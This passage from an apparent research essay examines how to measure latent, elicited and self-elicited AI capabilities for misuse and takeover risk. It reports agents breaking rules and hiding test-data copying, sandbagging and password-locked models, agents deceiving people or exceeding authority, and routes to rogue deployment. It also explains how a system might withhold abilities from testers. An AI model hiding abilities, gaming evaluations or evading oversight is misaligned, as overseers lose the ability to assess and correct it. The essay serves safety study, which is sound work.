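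The study is much more informative than a refusal rate because it comes close to testing what a funded attacker could do, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on what such an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. They also did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so the comparison probably understates how dangerous those models were and makes gpt-oss look worse relative to them than it was.

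Another limit is that the budget and methods date from 2025, while the weights remain available to anyone who later has better methods. If future enhancements bring compute-equivalent gains like those described earlier, people with old copies of the model will benefit too.

### Why released weights get a lower threshold

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a hosted one. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.AI, covers how capable a model can be before its developer should keep the weights private.

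A hosted model's score with its safeguards in place is a reasonable guide to what users will get, if the safeguards work. An open-weight model's score at release is not a reasonable guide, because users can undo its safety training with a handful of harmful training examples and raise its performance with further fine-tuning. A hosted model and an open-weight model with the same published score may therefore give attackers very different amounts of help.

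Release also exposes the model to everyone at once. The framework distinguishes four groups: ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools; skilled developers, who can do modest fine-tuning; professional teams, which can retrain a model fully; and well-resourced actors comparable to an AI company. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download. The largest models are still expensive to run and fine-tune, so well-funded groups pose most of the danger from them, at least at first.

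How much lower the threshold should be depends on how the developer measures capability. If the developer has fine-tuned its model as hard as a funded attacker would and uses that score, the score already includes much of the risk from fine-tuning, and lowering the threshold by the full amount would count that risk twice. The wider range of attackers, the lack of monitoring and the possibility of better methods later still justify some margin.

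Tse and colleagues also make the threshold depend on how well society can withstand an attack. The same model is less dangerous where DNA suppliers screen their orders and organisations defend their networks well. Open release can strengthen these defences because defenders get the model too, but it reduces the overall danger only if they adapt faster than attackers.

A developer can make a good case for a single release by arguing that the model adds nothing to what people can already download, and OpenAI relied partly on this argument for gpt-oss. But if each developer points to the previous release, the argument could justify almost anything while the total danger grows. Wallace et al. and Tse et al. both warn about this, and it is a strong reason to have an absolute threshold as well as a comparison with rivals.

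Releasing a model in stages lets a developer learn more before publishing the weights, which can't be undone. Z.AI first had vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access through its own service, and published the full weights only after completing safety evaluations. A developer can also reduce a model's latent capability by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that models trained this way resist malicious fine-tuning much better than models patched afterwards, though an attacker can still supply the missing information in a prompt. The evidence from gpt-oss is less encouraging, because OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as a comparable model whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced.

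Developers can use profiles of attackers to turn these general judgments into a test plan. James Zhang describes one of RAND's categories, a lone security professional with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. A red team could work within those limits, just as OpenAI's team worked within a budget of millions. Zhang wants developers to write the profile down before testing, as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. That would make it harder to choose a conveniently weak attacker after seeing the results. Only the profiles of people who can get an account matter for a hosted model, but all of them matter for an open-weight model, where elicitation should go as far as the most capable attacker could take it. Yet major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published little about the attackers they have in mind.

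The same reasoning applies to theft. Google DeepMind's policy assumes, plausibly, that the actors who would gain most from a model's help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are unlikely to have a cybercrime syndicate's ability to steal the weights. But if a syndicate stole the weights and published them, anyone could use them, including those actors.

### One task, three actors

An invented example shows how much these differences can matter. Suppose an attacker wants to break into a certain program and can check immediately whether an attack has worked. Without safeguards, the model succeeds on 1% of tries with a well-written prompt, 0.1% with a novice's prompts, and 3% after specialists fine-tune it. The guarded service lets through one in twenty of the novice's requests and closes the account after 40 requests. The expert, whom the developer has vetted, gets the unguarded version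 but can afford only 40 tries. The funded team runs the weights on its own computers and can afford 1,000 tries.

| Actor | Success per try | Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with the guarded service | 0.005% | 40 | 0.2% |
| Vetted expert with the unguarded service | 1% | 40 | 33% |
| Funded team with the weights | 3% | 1,000 | Almost 100% |

With only 40 tries, the team's fine-tuning would give it a 70% chance. The other 960 tries make success almost certain.

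Now suppose the team publishes a copy without safeguards, and the novice runs it 1,000 times. The novice's chance of success rises from 0.2% to 63%, although the novice's skill and prompts haven't improved. So a developer can't assess the novice separately from the team once the weights are released.

The expert's 33% is usable capability, not uplift. If the expert could have broken in 30% of the time without the model, the uplift is only 3 percentage points. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an actor's existing resources to a partly built ladder, and a model to something that adds rungs. A novice, an expert, an organisation and a state start at different heights, so the same model may take one of them to the top and leave another far below.

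The arithmetic depends on tries that take little time and few resources and can be checked automatically. Such tries are common in hacking and rare in laboratory biology, where a single try can take weeks and use up materials, and a failure may have many causes. Asking a model a thousand times will produce a thousand written plans, but someone still has to find out which ones work. CSIS cites a study in which people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol when they had a leading model, and contrasts it with the Active Site trial of physical work.

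### Cheap access and peak ability in the cyberattacks of 2026

In the example, the number of tries mattered more than the quality of each one. If hacking works like that in practice, attacks should increase as capable models become cheap and easy to obtain, even if attackers don't have the best ones. Evidence from late 2026 mostly fits this prediction.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open-weight models or with illicitly resold access to hosted models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used no new techniques, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

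This is good evidence that a moderately capable model can do damage when it is cheap to use. Resold accounts also undermine any estimate of usable capability that assumes the customer is the person using the model. The warning is weaker evidence about the most sophisticated attacks, because defenders are least likely to notice those.

Figures on software flaws are harder to interpret. By mid-November 2026, people and AI systems had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that had hardly changed (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, 2026).

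The share of flaws that attackers exploited held steady, but the number roughly doubled, from under 700 (1.4% of fewer than 50,000) to 1,400 (1.4% of 100,000). If better models had made it much easier to turn any known flaw into an attack, the share would probably have risen, and so far it has not. Attackers may have no use for most flaws, however easy they are to exploit. These figures therefore suggest that the ability to find flaws is not the only thing limiting attacks, but they can't separate the effect of price from that of ability.

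Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the same held for the task in the example, a novice with an unguarded copy who could pay for 77 tries this year could pay for 1,000 next year. The chance that at least one try succeeds would rise from 7% to 63%, even if each try were no more likely to succeed. The estimate reflects newer models reaching the same score more cheaply, not a particular old model becoming cheaper to run, but the difference hardly matters to someone who only wants the result.

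For most attacks, cheap access probably matters more than peak ability. Peak ability matters for attacks that a cheap model would fail at even in 1,000 tries. It also indicates what cheap models will soon be able to do. James Zhang cites an estimate by Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the leading hosted ones by six months to a year. By that estimate, a developer that finds a dangerous new hacking skill in a guarded model has at most a year before attackers may be able to download a model with similar skill.

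## Takeover: what a misaligned system could use without human help

People who misuse a model get only as much out of it as their skill, money and access allow. A misaligned system would use its own abilities, which suggests that the danger of takeover depends on latent capability.

1. Tests record what people have managed to elicit, and the weights may allow much more.
2. People fall short because they haven't found the right prompt, tool or training method.
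3. A system with its own aims chooses its next step itself, so it need not wait for a human to find the right prompt.
4. It could therefore use abilities that no tester has seen, and developers should plan for the latent level.

The gains from reasoning training support the first step. The third step is wrong because a system can't necessarily use an ability that is latent in its weights. GPT-4o, for example, probably had considerable latent reasoning ability, but it could not have reasoned like o1 without extra training. Someone would have had to run that training, or GPT-4o would have needed the means to run it on itself.

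The relevant notion for takeover is therefore self-elicited capability:

$$C_{\text{self}} = \max_{m \in M_{\text{self}}} S(w, m, s).$$

Here $M_{\text{self}}$ is the set of methods the system can carry out from wherever it is running, and $s$ is its actual setting. A model that answers customers from its developer's computers may have no more access to its own weights than the customers do, in which case $M_{\text{self}}$ contains no fine-tuning.

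Even this formula gives the system's maximum performance, which it can reach only by choosing the best available method. A system that misjudges its own abilities may choose a worse one. To get near the maximum, a system needs some idea of what it could do, a way to practise and see the results, and the computing power, money or access that the method requires.

### Abilities that surface in real work

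In the least demanding route, a situation in deployment happens to trigger behaviour that never appeared in testing, which requires no plan or self-knowledge from the system. Clymer's programming assistant that plants backdoors is an example.

Long tasks bring out behaviour that short tests would miss. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) gave AI agents ten hours and one graphics processor to train a small language model for a particular test. Nobody prompted the agents to cheat, but some did. About two and a half hours in, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that the rules forbade it to generate training data with OpenAI's service. After hours of failed training runs it did so anyway, probably because the rule was no longer in the text it could see. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes copied test questions into its training data, and in one case it renamed the functions in them, which made the copying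 harder to spot. An AI judge flagged Opus 4.6 in 12 instances across 84 runs.

This is good evidence that agents do things in the seventh hour that they don't do in the first. It is weaker evidence of hidden skill, because renaming a function is easy, and the surprise was only that the agents broke the rules.

Skills that appear only by chance are also more useful for some harms than for others. Suppose a situation that triggers a dangerous skill arises in one session in 100,000, and a model handles ten million sessions a day. The skill then appears about 100 times a day, which is a serious problem if a single backdoor is enough to cause the harm. A takeover would take many steps, so a system attempting one would need to be able to use its skills on demand. If it needed ten different skills, and each appeared independently 10% of the time it was needed, all ten would appear in sequence once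 in ten billion attempts. Retrying improves those odds, but only while humans overlook the failures.

### Withholding an ability, and knowing that it is there

A system might also hide from testers an ability it can use at will. The system itself then creates the gap between elicited and self-elicited capability. This requires self-knowledge but no extra computing power.

How much self-knowledge a system needs to hide an ability depends on how it hides it. Failing every question on a subject takes very little self-knowledge, but it might arouse suspicion if the model is good at everything else. Scoring at a plausible lower level is harder, as Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* For example, a model might be able to solve 60 of 100 problems but expect to solve 90, including those 60. If it wants to score 45, it makes a real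 attempt at 45 of the 90 and fails the rest on purpose. Only two thirds of its real attempts succeed, so it scores 30. Barkan and colleagues think current models would undershoot by enough for testers to notice.

They based this on three experiments, with models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first, they asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models showed some improvement.

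In the second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each paying \$1 for success and costing \$1 for failure, and repeated this for 512 sequences. They chose tasks so that the model could do about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only those it could complete would average 50 cents per contract offered. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its losses and was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. The models that improved did so mostly by accepting fewer contracts, and they got only slightly better at picking the ones they could complete.

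In the third experiment, models tried to repair real software in up to 70 steps and estimated their chances of success after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident.

Harder tasks gave similar results. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult software repairs. Separate copies of each model then estimated the chance of success. Some copies were given the task description and the existing code, and others were given the finished repair. The last two columns of the table show how often a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 50%.

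| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work | Success ranked above failure, before the work | Success ranked above failure, after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 62% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 53% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 55% |

Seeing the finished repair seems to have made the estimates slightly worse, perhaps because a wrong repair can look convincing. With 100 tasks, though, the differences could be due to chance. Telling the copies to look for bugs before estimating lowered their confidence.

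Such errors would matter a great deal to a system planning something that humans would punish. If getting caught would be three times as bad for it as success would be good, an attempt makes sense only when the chance of success is above 75%. Gemini's average estimate would be above that threshold, yet about four attempts in five would fail. Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so overconfident models would probably make such attempts. Their overconfidence offers some protection, because rash attempts tend to fail where people can see them, although a failed attempt can still do damage.

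It may not last, because a system with a record of its past results could correct for general overconfidence with simple arithmetic. When Kaddour and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction of this kind to GPT-5.2 Codex, its estimates matched its success rate almost exactly. But such a correction doesn't help a system tell the tasks it will complete from the ones it will fail, and the models were little better than chance at that.

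Models may also have more self-knowledge than researchers have elicited by asking them how confident they are. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that large models gave accurate probabilities when multiple-choice questions were in the right format, and that training could teach a model to predict which questions it would answer correctly. The trained models' estimates were less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of tasks. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that, across 12 models and 38 tasks, models' ratings of effort and ability predicted success better than their ratings of confidence.

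All these studies tested predictions about work done in the usual way. To exploit a latent ability, a system would have to predict how well it could do with a scaffold it had never used or after training it had never had. That is harder to predict, and a system that has never shown an ability has no successes of its own to learn from.

### Rewriting the scaffold and spending more

A system could try things and keep what works, even if it can't predict what would help. Agents already improve their own scaffolds this way. The survey *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes agents that diagnose their recurring failures and patch the software they run on, and others that rewrite their own procedure for making improvements.

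Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, tested the idea with little human help. Each model started with a 49-line scaffold that did little more than pass commands to a computer and return the output. The model attempted 60 tasks from five benchmarks. A new session of the same model, using the same scaffold, then read the complete records, including scores and graders' comments, and rewrote the scaffold. After five rounds, each with new tasks, Xu tested the resulting scaffold on tasks the model had not seen.

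The scaffolds that GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 wrote scored about 5 points higher than the original. They did about as well as Codex and Claude Code, which professional engineers had built for such work. The models had added features such as shortening long outputs, summarising old history and running a separate review before finishing. On five further benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold also matched Codex, though most of its improvement over the original came from one test of information search.

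The two stronger models raised their self-elicited capability to about the level that engineers had already elicited, but not clearly beyond it. This suggests that a system need not wait for humans to build good tools, but it gives little evidence that a system would quickly find large abilities its developers had missed. The weaker models gained less. GLM-5.3-Flash improved by under 2 points, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna's scaffold did worse than the original. If that pattern holds beyond these four models, self-elicitation will become more of a concern as models improve.

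Xu's models also had a grader, which a covert system would often lack. They could see which attempts had failed and often why. A system can get similar feedback on a program by running it, but it can't easily rehearse deceiving a particular security team, because the only reliable test is to try the deception on that team, and a failure would expose it. It might practice on a simulation instead, but its success would then depend on how well it understood the team.

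Getting more computation requires money or access to computers, and a better scaffold can partly substitute for both. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, the text a model processes per solved task can vary tenfold between scaffolds. Extra computation helps only a system that can use it well. Rank and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five of its ten hours, and that agents with a 20-hour limit often quit before the tenth hour. In their tests, GPT-5.1 Codex Max used nearly twice as much text when set to reason longer, but scored slightly lower.

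### Training a copy

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that no prompt or scaffold would. To fine-tune itself, a system would need a copy of its own weights, suitable hardware and the skill to run the training. PostTrainBench measures that skill fairly directly.

Rank and colleagues started from four base models, which had learned to continue text but had not been trained to follow instructions. They paired each with seven tests, in subjects from mathematics to health advice, and had an agent train the model for one test at a time. The agent had to find its own data, choose a method and write the training program. It could not train on the test questions or submit a different model. In November 2026, *TrainExplorer* reported newer results, including those of a system that draws on a library of over 300 research papers and changes one part of the training at a time.

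| Who prepared the models | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (base models given only the question) | 7.5% |
| Nobody (base models given a few worked examples in most prompts) | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
| GLM-5.2 using TrainExplorer | 39.0% |
| The models' own developers | 51.1% |

In March, the best agent closed 36% of the gap between the base models and the developers' versions, and the best agent in November closed 72%. On function calling (writing correctly formatted commands for other software), the models GPT-5.6 Sol trained averaged 94%, while the developers' versions averaged 85%. However, the developers had trained theirs for many purposes, while the agents could concentrate on one test.

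The early gains look less impressive beside the second row of the table. Rank and colleagues expected agents to get from 7.5% to around 30% fairly easily, because base models often fail by giving answers in the wrong format. Scores near 40% probably reflect more than fixing the format. But a finished frontier model has already had extensive post-training, so the easiest gains are gone. Small models can also learn from the answers of larger ones, and several of the agents' best results on creative writing and health advice came this way, but the most capable model has no larger model to learn from.

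An agent can also fail to search widely enough. In *TrainExplorer*'s experiments, Claude Code running GLM-5.2 changed its basic training strategy in only 9.5% of cases, usually refining its first idea instead. TrainExplorer raised the rate to 37.5% with the same model. A system that stays close to its first idea explores only a small part of $M_{\text{self}}$, and a human research community trying many approaches may well find more.

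Skill at training models is easy to improve, though. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected records of stronger models training other models, kept 324 good sessions and fine-tuned an open-weight Qwen model on them. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above GPT-5.5's. It completed at least one training run in 15 of the 28 pairings of model and test before fine-tuning, and in all 28 afterwards. A test of a model's ability to train others may therefore underestimate how well it could do so after light fine-tuning.

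No agent in these studies trained a copy of itself, and Gao and colleagues say they have not had their model train its own successor. The models they trained had at most about 4 billion weights, and renting the hardware for one ten-hour session cost up to \$30. A frontier model is far larger, and the earlier estimate for GPT-4 suggests that fine-tuning one could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A developer could easily afford that, but an unauthorised program would have to steal the money or divert the hardware without raising suspicion. It would also face its own alignment problem, because further training could give the copy different aims.

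A system with access to its own weights, ample hardware and a long time unobserved could approach its latent capability on tasks where it can check its results. Developers who can't rule out those conditions have good reason to plan for the latent level. If they can rule them out, the latent level overstates what the system could use.

### What METR found at four companies

Whether a real system could obtain such conditions depends on where it runs and what people let it do. Models that AI companies use internally are the most important case, since they may be more capable than any model on sale and often work on the companies' own software. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR assessed such models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with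 private information about how staff used the models.

METR divided its evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether attempts could succeed, given the safeguards). Means corresponds closely to self-elicited capability, while opportunity concerns the setting $s$. The division matters because a capable agent would not start a takeover if it had no inclination to cause harm or no opportunity to do so.

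As for means, the agents were strong at tasks where progress is easy to verify. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that they rebuilt existing programs, found security flaws and made software run faster, finishing some projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an adversary. METR based these findings on six benchmarks, how the companies used the agents, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

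A takeover would depend most on the areas where systems are weak. These areas are also the hardest for a system to practise, because feedback is slow or dangerous to obtain. Testers have the same difficulty, so latent ability at stealth or strategy could be well above anything on record, but the lack of feedback would hold back the system too.

On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to. Some of these actions were egregious, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Cheating to finish a task is not yet scheming for control, though both may involve hiding things from the people in charge.

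METR concluded overall that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

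Outsiders can check this only to a limited extent because the companies cooperated voluntarily. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice, and each could remove private information from the report. METR also admits it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its conclusions. It stands by those conclusions and had the final say on the text.

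Even a small rogue deployment could matter for self-elicitation, because it would give a system some computing power and time to experiment unobserved. But it would be far from a takeover. As the AI safety organisation Redwood Research points out in *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, a system that had escaped its developer's control would still have to outcompete humanity. Redwood also argues that greater capability adds to the danger because more capable systems are more likely to become seriously misaligned without anyone noticing, and because people will give them more work, more freedom and less supervision. The second effect enlarges $M_{\text{self}}$ without any change to the weights.

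The essay offers rough guesses of the risk at a company that takes no special precautions against hidden misalignment. Systems that triple the pace of AI research would pose risks about as bad as a 0.25% chance of takeover. The figure rises to 5% for systems that speed up research tenfold and 25% for those just able to automate it completely. These are one writer's judgments, but they imply that most of the danger comes well after a system could first escape.

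### When a person gives the order

This section has so far assumed that the system gets no human help. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that threat models should not depend on whether a human or an AI is behind the harm. As models become agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something by itself. What happens next may look much as it would if the agent had started on its own. Ngo suggests thinking instead about misaligned coalitions, groups of humans and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately, whether humans or AIs are in charge.

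The objection matters for measuring capability because a person who hands a task to an agent can draw on the agent's ways of eliciting capability as well as their own. In the computer-based biology study described earlier, models alone often outscored the novices using them, so a novice who let the best model do the work would often have done better. Once agents can carry out a whole task, a user's lack of skill no longer reliably limits the capability they can use.

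People can also remove the limits on a misaligned system by renting hardware, opening accounts, supplying a stolen copy of the weights or reporting whether a plan worked. The people and the system may therefore be able to do more together than either could alone, and an assessment that assumes no human help would miss this. Ngo adds that the danger depends heavily on whether a system is on a lone server, on the computers of an AI company with a million users, or throughout a major military. That supports measuring capability in the system's actual setting.

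Treating takeover and misuse as a single threat model would hide a conflict between their remedies. *Misalignment or misuse?*, a paper accepted by the journal *Philosophical Studies*, argues that many techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that faithfully does what people want is less of a takeover risk but more useful to a terrorist. The difference also affects how to interpret a capability test, because a model that does whatever its user asks will probably also try its best when a tester asks, while a system with its own aims may have a reason not to.

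## Whether testing can find abilities that nobody has yet brought out

A model may do badly on a test because it lacks the ability, because the testers don't know how to bring it out, or because the model is sandbagging. Fine-tuning on the tested task might solve the last two problems, since training pushes the weights towards better scores even if nobody has found the right prompt and the model is underperforming on purpose. If fine-tuning always worked, testers could close the gap between elicited and latent capability with enough effort.

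### Hubinger's case for training before testing

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, argued in 2023 that tests which train the model can reliably measure what it could do if it tried. He did not think they could show what it would choose to do. He also asked what a tester using each method has to assume before concluding from a low score that the model lacks an ability.

| Method | What testers need | What they must assume about the model |
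|---|---|---|
| Testing without training | Test tasks | It isn't gaming the test |
| Reinforcement learning on the task, then testing | A way to score attempts | It isn't avoiding the actions that would succeed |
| Training on worked examples, then testing on others from the same random split | Correct examples | It can't interfere with how training changes it |

Hubinger expected tests that don't train the model to become untrustworthy as models advance, because a model that recognises a test can answer strategically. Reinforcement learning penalises such answers, but it can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows at least occasionally. Testers can supply some human examples to start the process, but they often choose reinforcement learning because they can score the task and can't do it themselves. Hubinger suggested starting from weak examples, which are easier to produce,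 and using reinforcement learning to improve on them.

Training on worked examples doesn't depend on the model's own attempts. In Hubinger's illustration, testers write multiple-choice questions about biological weapons, split them at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. To hide its knowledge, the model would have to influence its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking. Hubinger thought this was so hard that such tests would probably stay reliable until models were well beyond human level, unless developers gave a model access to its own weights or a place to record commitments.

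*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* offers some later support. Researchers have tried to build models whose safety training survives further fine-tuning. One method optimises the weights directly for this, but several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo the protection. If developers with full control of training can't make a model resist, a model that controls only its own outputs is probably even less able to do so. Better protection methods may change that, and the argument applies only to training on worked examples.

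Training a model on worked examples can also miss abilities, as a reader of Hubinger's essay pointed out. A model that copies expert players of the video game Q\*bert may never reach an enormous score, while reinforcement learning might find a bug in the game that produces one. Hubinger agreed that training on examples measures whether a model can do a task as humans do it, while reinforcement learning measures whether it can do the task at all. A tester worried about harm usually needs to know the latter.

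### Clymer's argument and how it can fail

Josh Clymer, whose work on bounding what deployment might trigger came up earlier, worries less about gradient hacking than about what he calls boring failures. He set out what a developer would have to show before relying on fine-tuning:

1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training signal penalises this underperformance.
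3. When training penalises underperformance, it removes it, or at least enough of it for the final score to be a cautious estimate.
4. A low score after training therefore means that the model would do little better in deployment.

The third premise is plausible for sandbagging because "don't hold back" is a simple rule. A few examples are enough to stop a model from refusing requests, so a few might also stop it from failing on purpose. But each premise can be false, often without any scheming by the model.

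The training tasks may not include the ones on which the model underperforms. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. If the model holds back on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test half, so the model never trains on it. A set of thousands of similar questions largely avoids the problem, but realistic tests of dangerous behaviour are few and varied. Testers may also choose different tasks for training on purpose, because practising the tested task could teach the model a skill it didn't have. This makes them less likely to overstate the model's ability but more likely to leave some of it hidden.

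Training can penalise underperformance only if someone can demonstrate or judge good performance. People can spend a week producing an example of something a model does in five minutes, so Clymer thinks this requirement may become a general problem only when models are far better than humans. It could be a problem sooner for particular skills. For example, a model trained on much of the internet might recognise the owner of an anonymous account from their writing style, and a hurried tester wouldn't think to demonstrate that.

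The best strategy for a model may also be one that no human would use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as the human experts. An agent trained to copy the experts might score worse than one left to work its own way. Reinforcement learning can find strategies that nobody demonstrated, but it may have too many possibilities to search.

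Even a good training signal may not remove the underperformance. Expert demonstrations are expensive, and a developer may not be able to afford enough of them. Rare failures also have little effect on training. Deliberately failing one task in 1,000 lowers a model's average score by at most 0.1 percentage points, even though that task may determine whether the model is judged safe.

Some abilities may be impossible to train directly because they arise from generalisation. Clymer imagines a model that was trained to learn from experience over several days and can then keep learning for a month. Training methods for the kind of network he has in mind work poorly over such long periods. Developers might therefore be unable to train the model to display its month-long learning, even with more demonstrations.

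### Recovering abilities hidden behind a password

Researchers can test parts of this argument by hiding an ability in a model themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion weights to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the good performance without the password. The models' score with the password showed how much performance there was to recover.

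The four main tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining faults in code and answering multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer carries little information.

The training also carried over between hidden abilities. Demonstrations from one school subject usually restored performance in the others, and the same happened between programming and mathematics, even when each had its own password. Demonstrations from a subject that had not been used in the locking were not very effective, although the models also underperformed in such subjects.

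Weak demonstrations worked less well. When the examples came from an older model, Llama 7B, the locked models improved beyond Llama 7B but often stayed far below their performance with the password, no matter how many examples they were given. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this weakens any conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. People testing a model more capable than themselves would face the same limit.

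Reinforcement learning often succeeded without any demonstrations. In one method, the model answered 640 problems in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64 answers from each round. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faults, as long as the model's answers were right often enough while it was still locked. The method did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated another model that could hardly do any, and it failed when the locked model produced random text.

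The model's initial success rate matters a great deal. Fifty rounds give 32,000 attempts. A model that succeeds on 1% of them produces about six correct answers in the first round, which is enough to start learning from. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts has only about a 3% chance of producing even one correct answer in the entire run.

Fine-tuning may hide an ability only superficially, which would make it unusually easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also trained very small models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. Demonstrations unlocked these models too, but it took two to four times as many as for models locked by later fine-tuning.

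In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared more techniques on password-locked models, including prompts with worked examples, training the model not to refuse, and supervised fine-tuning. The methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective, according to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026). Jang and colleagues also found that models built to resist elicitation by reinforcement learning did resist it, but supervised training on benign examples quickly restored the suppressed ability.

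### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

In these experiments, the researchers knew that the model was hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gave testers a harder problem. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on at least one test. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. The three honest models had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, that could make them look suspicious.

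The testers first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, which was still worse than chance.

Training on one correct demonstration of the tested task, written by a stronger model, nevertheless brought both sandbagging models back to at least their full performance. The testers caught only one of them because the other held back on a single test, a set of hacking puzzles that required tools, and they ran out of time to train it on tasks of that kind. Training it on other tasks left its hacking score unchanged. After the game, the researchers trained it on a correct demonstration of the hacking task, and the score rose by about 35 percentage points.

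The sandbagging model that the testers caught had held back on many tests, and training it on almost any one of them improved the rest. This fits the password experiments, where training also carried over between hidden abilities. But the other model's hacking score did not change, so training on tasks where a model is already trying may not reveal what it is hiding elsewhere. Narrow sandbagging is therefore a serious problem for Clymer's first premise, because testers have to train on the right task before they know anything is wrong.

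Honest models also improved after demonstrations, which could make them look as if they had been sandbagging. One gained 10 points on a science test after a single demonstration, so the testers repeatedly accused it wrongly. In noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100% because the computer opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the demonstrated game. Even the 35-point gain on the hacking puzzles overstated the sandbagging, since the password that switched it off added only 13 points.

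A developer who needs only a cautious estimate of a model's abilities can use the higher score without deciding why it rose. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training on the tested task as a short-term way to remove any sandbagging. The developer would still want to know whether the model was sandbagging, because a model that deliberately hides one thing may have aims that affect its behavior in other situations.

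The experiment used only two difficult sandbagging models, both derived from the same Llama model, and only tests with clear right answers. The researchers also trained the models directly to underperform. A model that sandbags without such training might be easier to catch if it reasons about its plan where people can read it, or harder to catch if it adapts to the testing.

### When testers cannot train on the right answers

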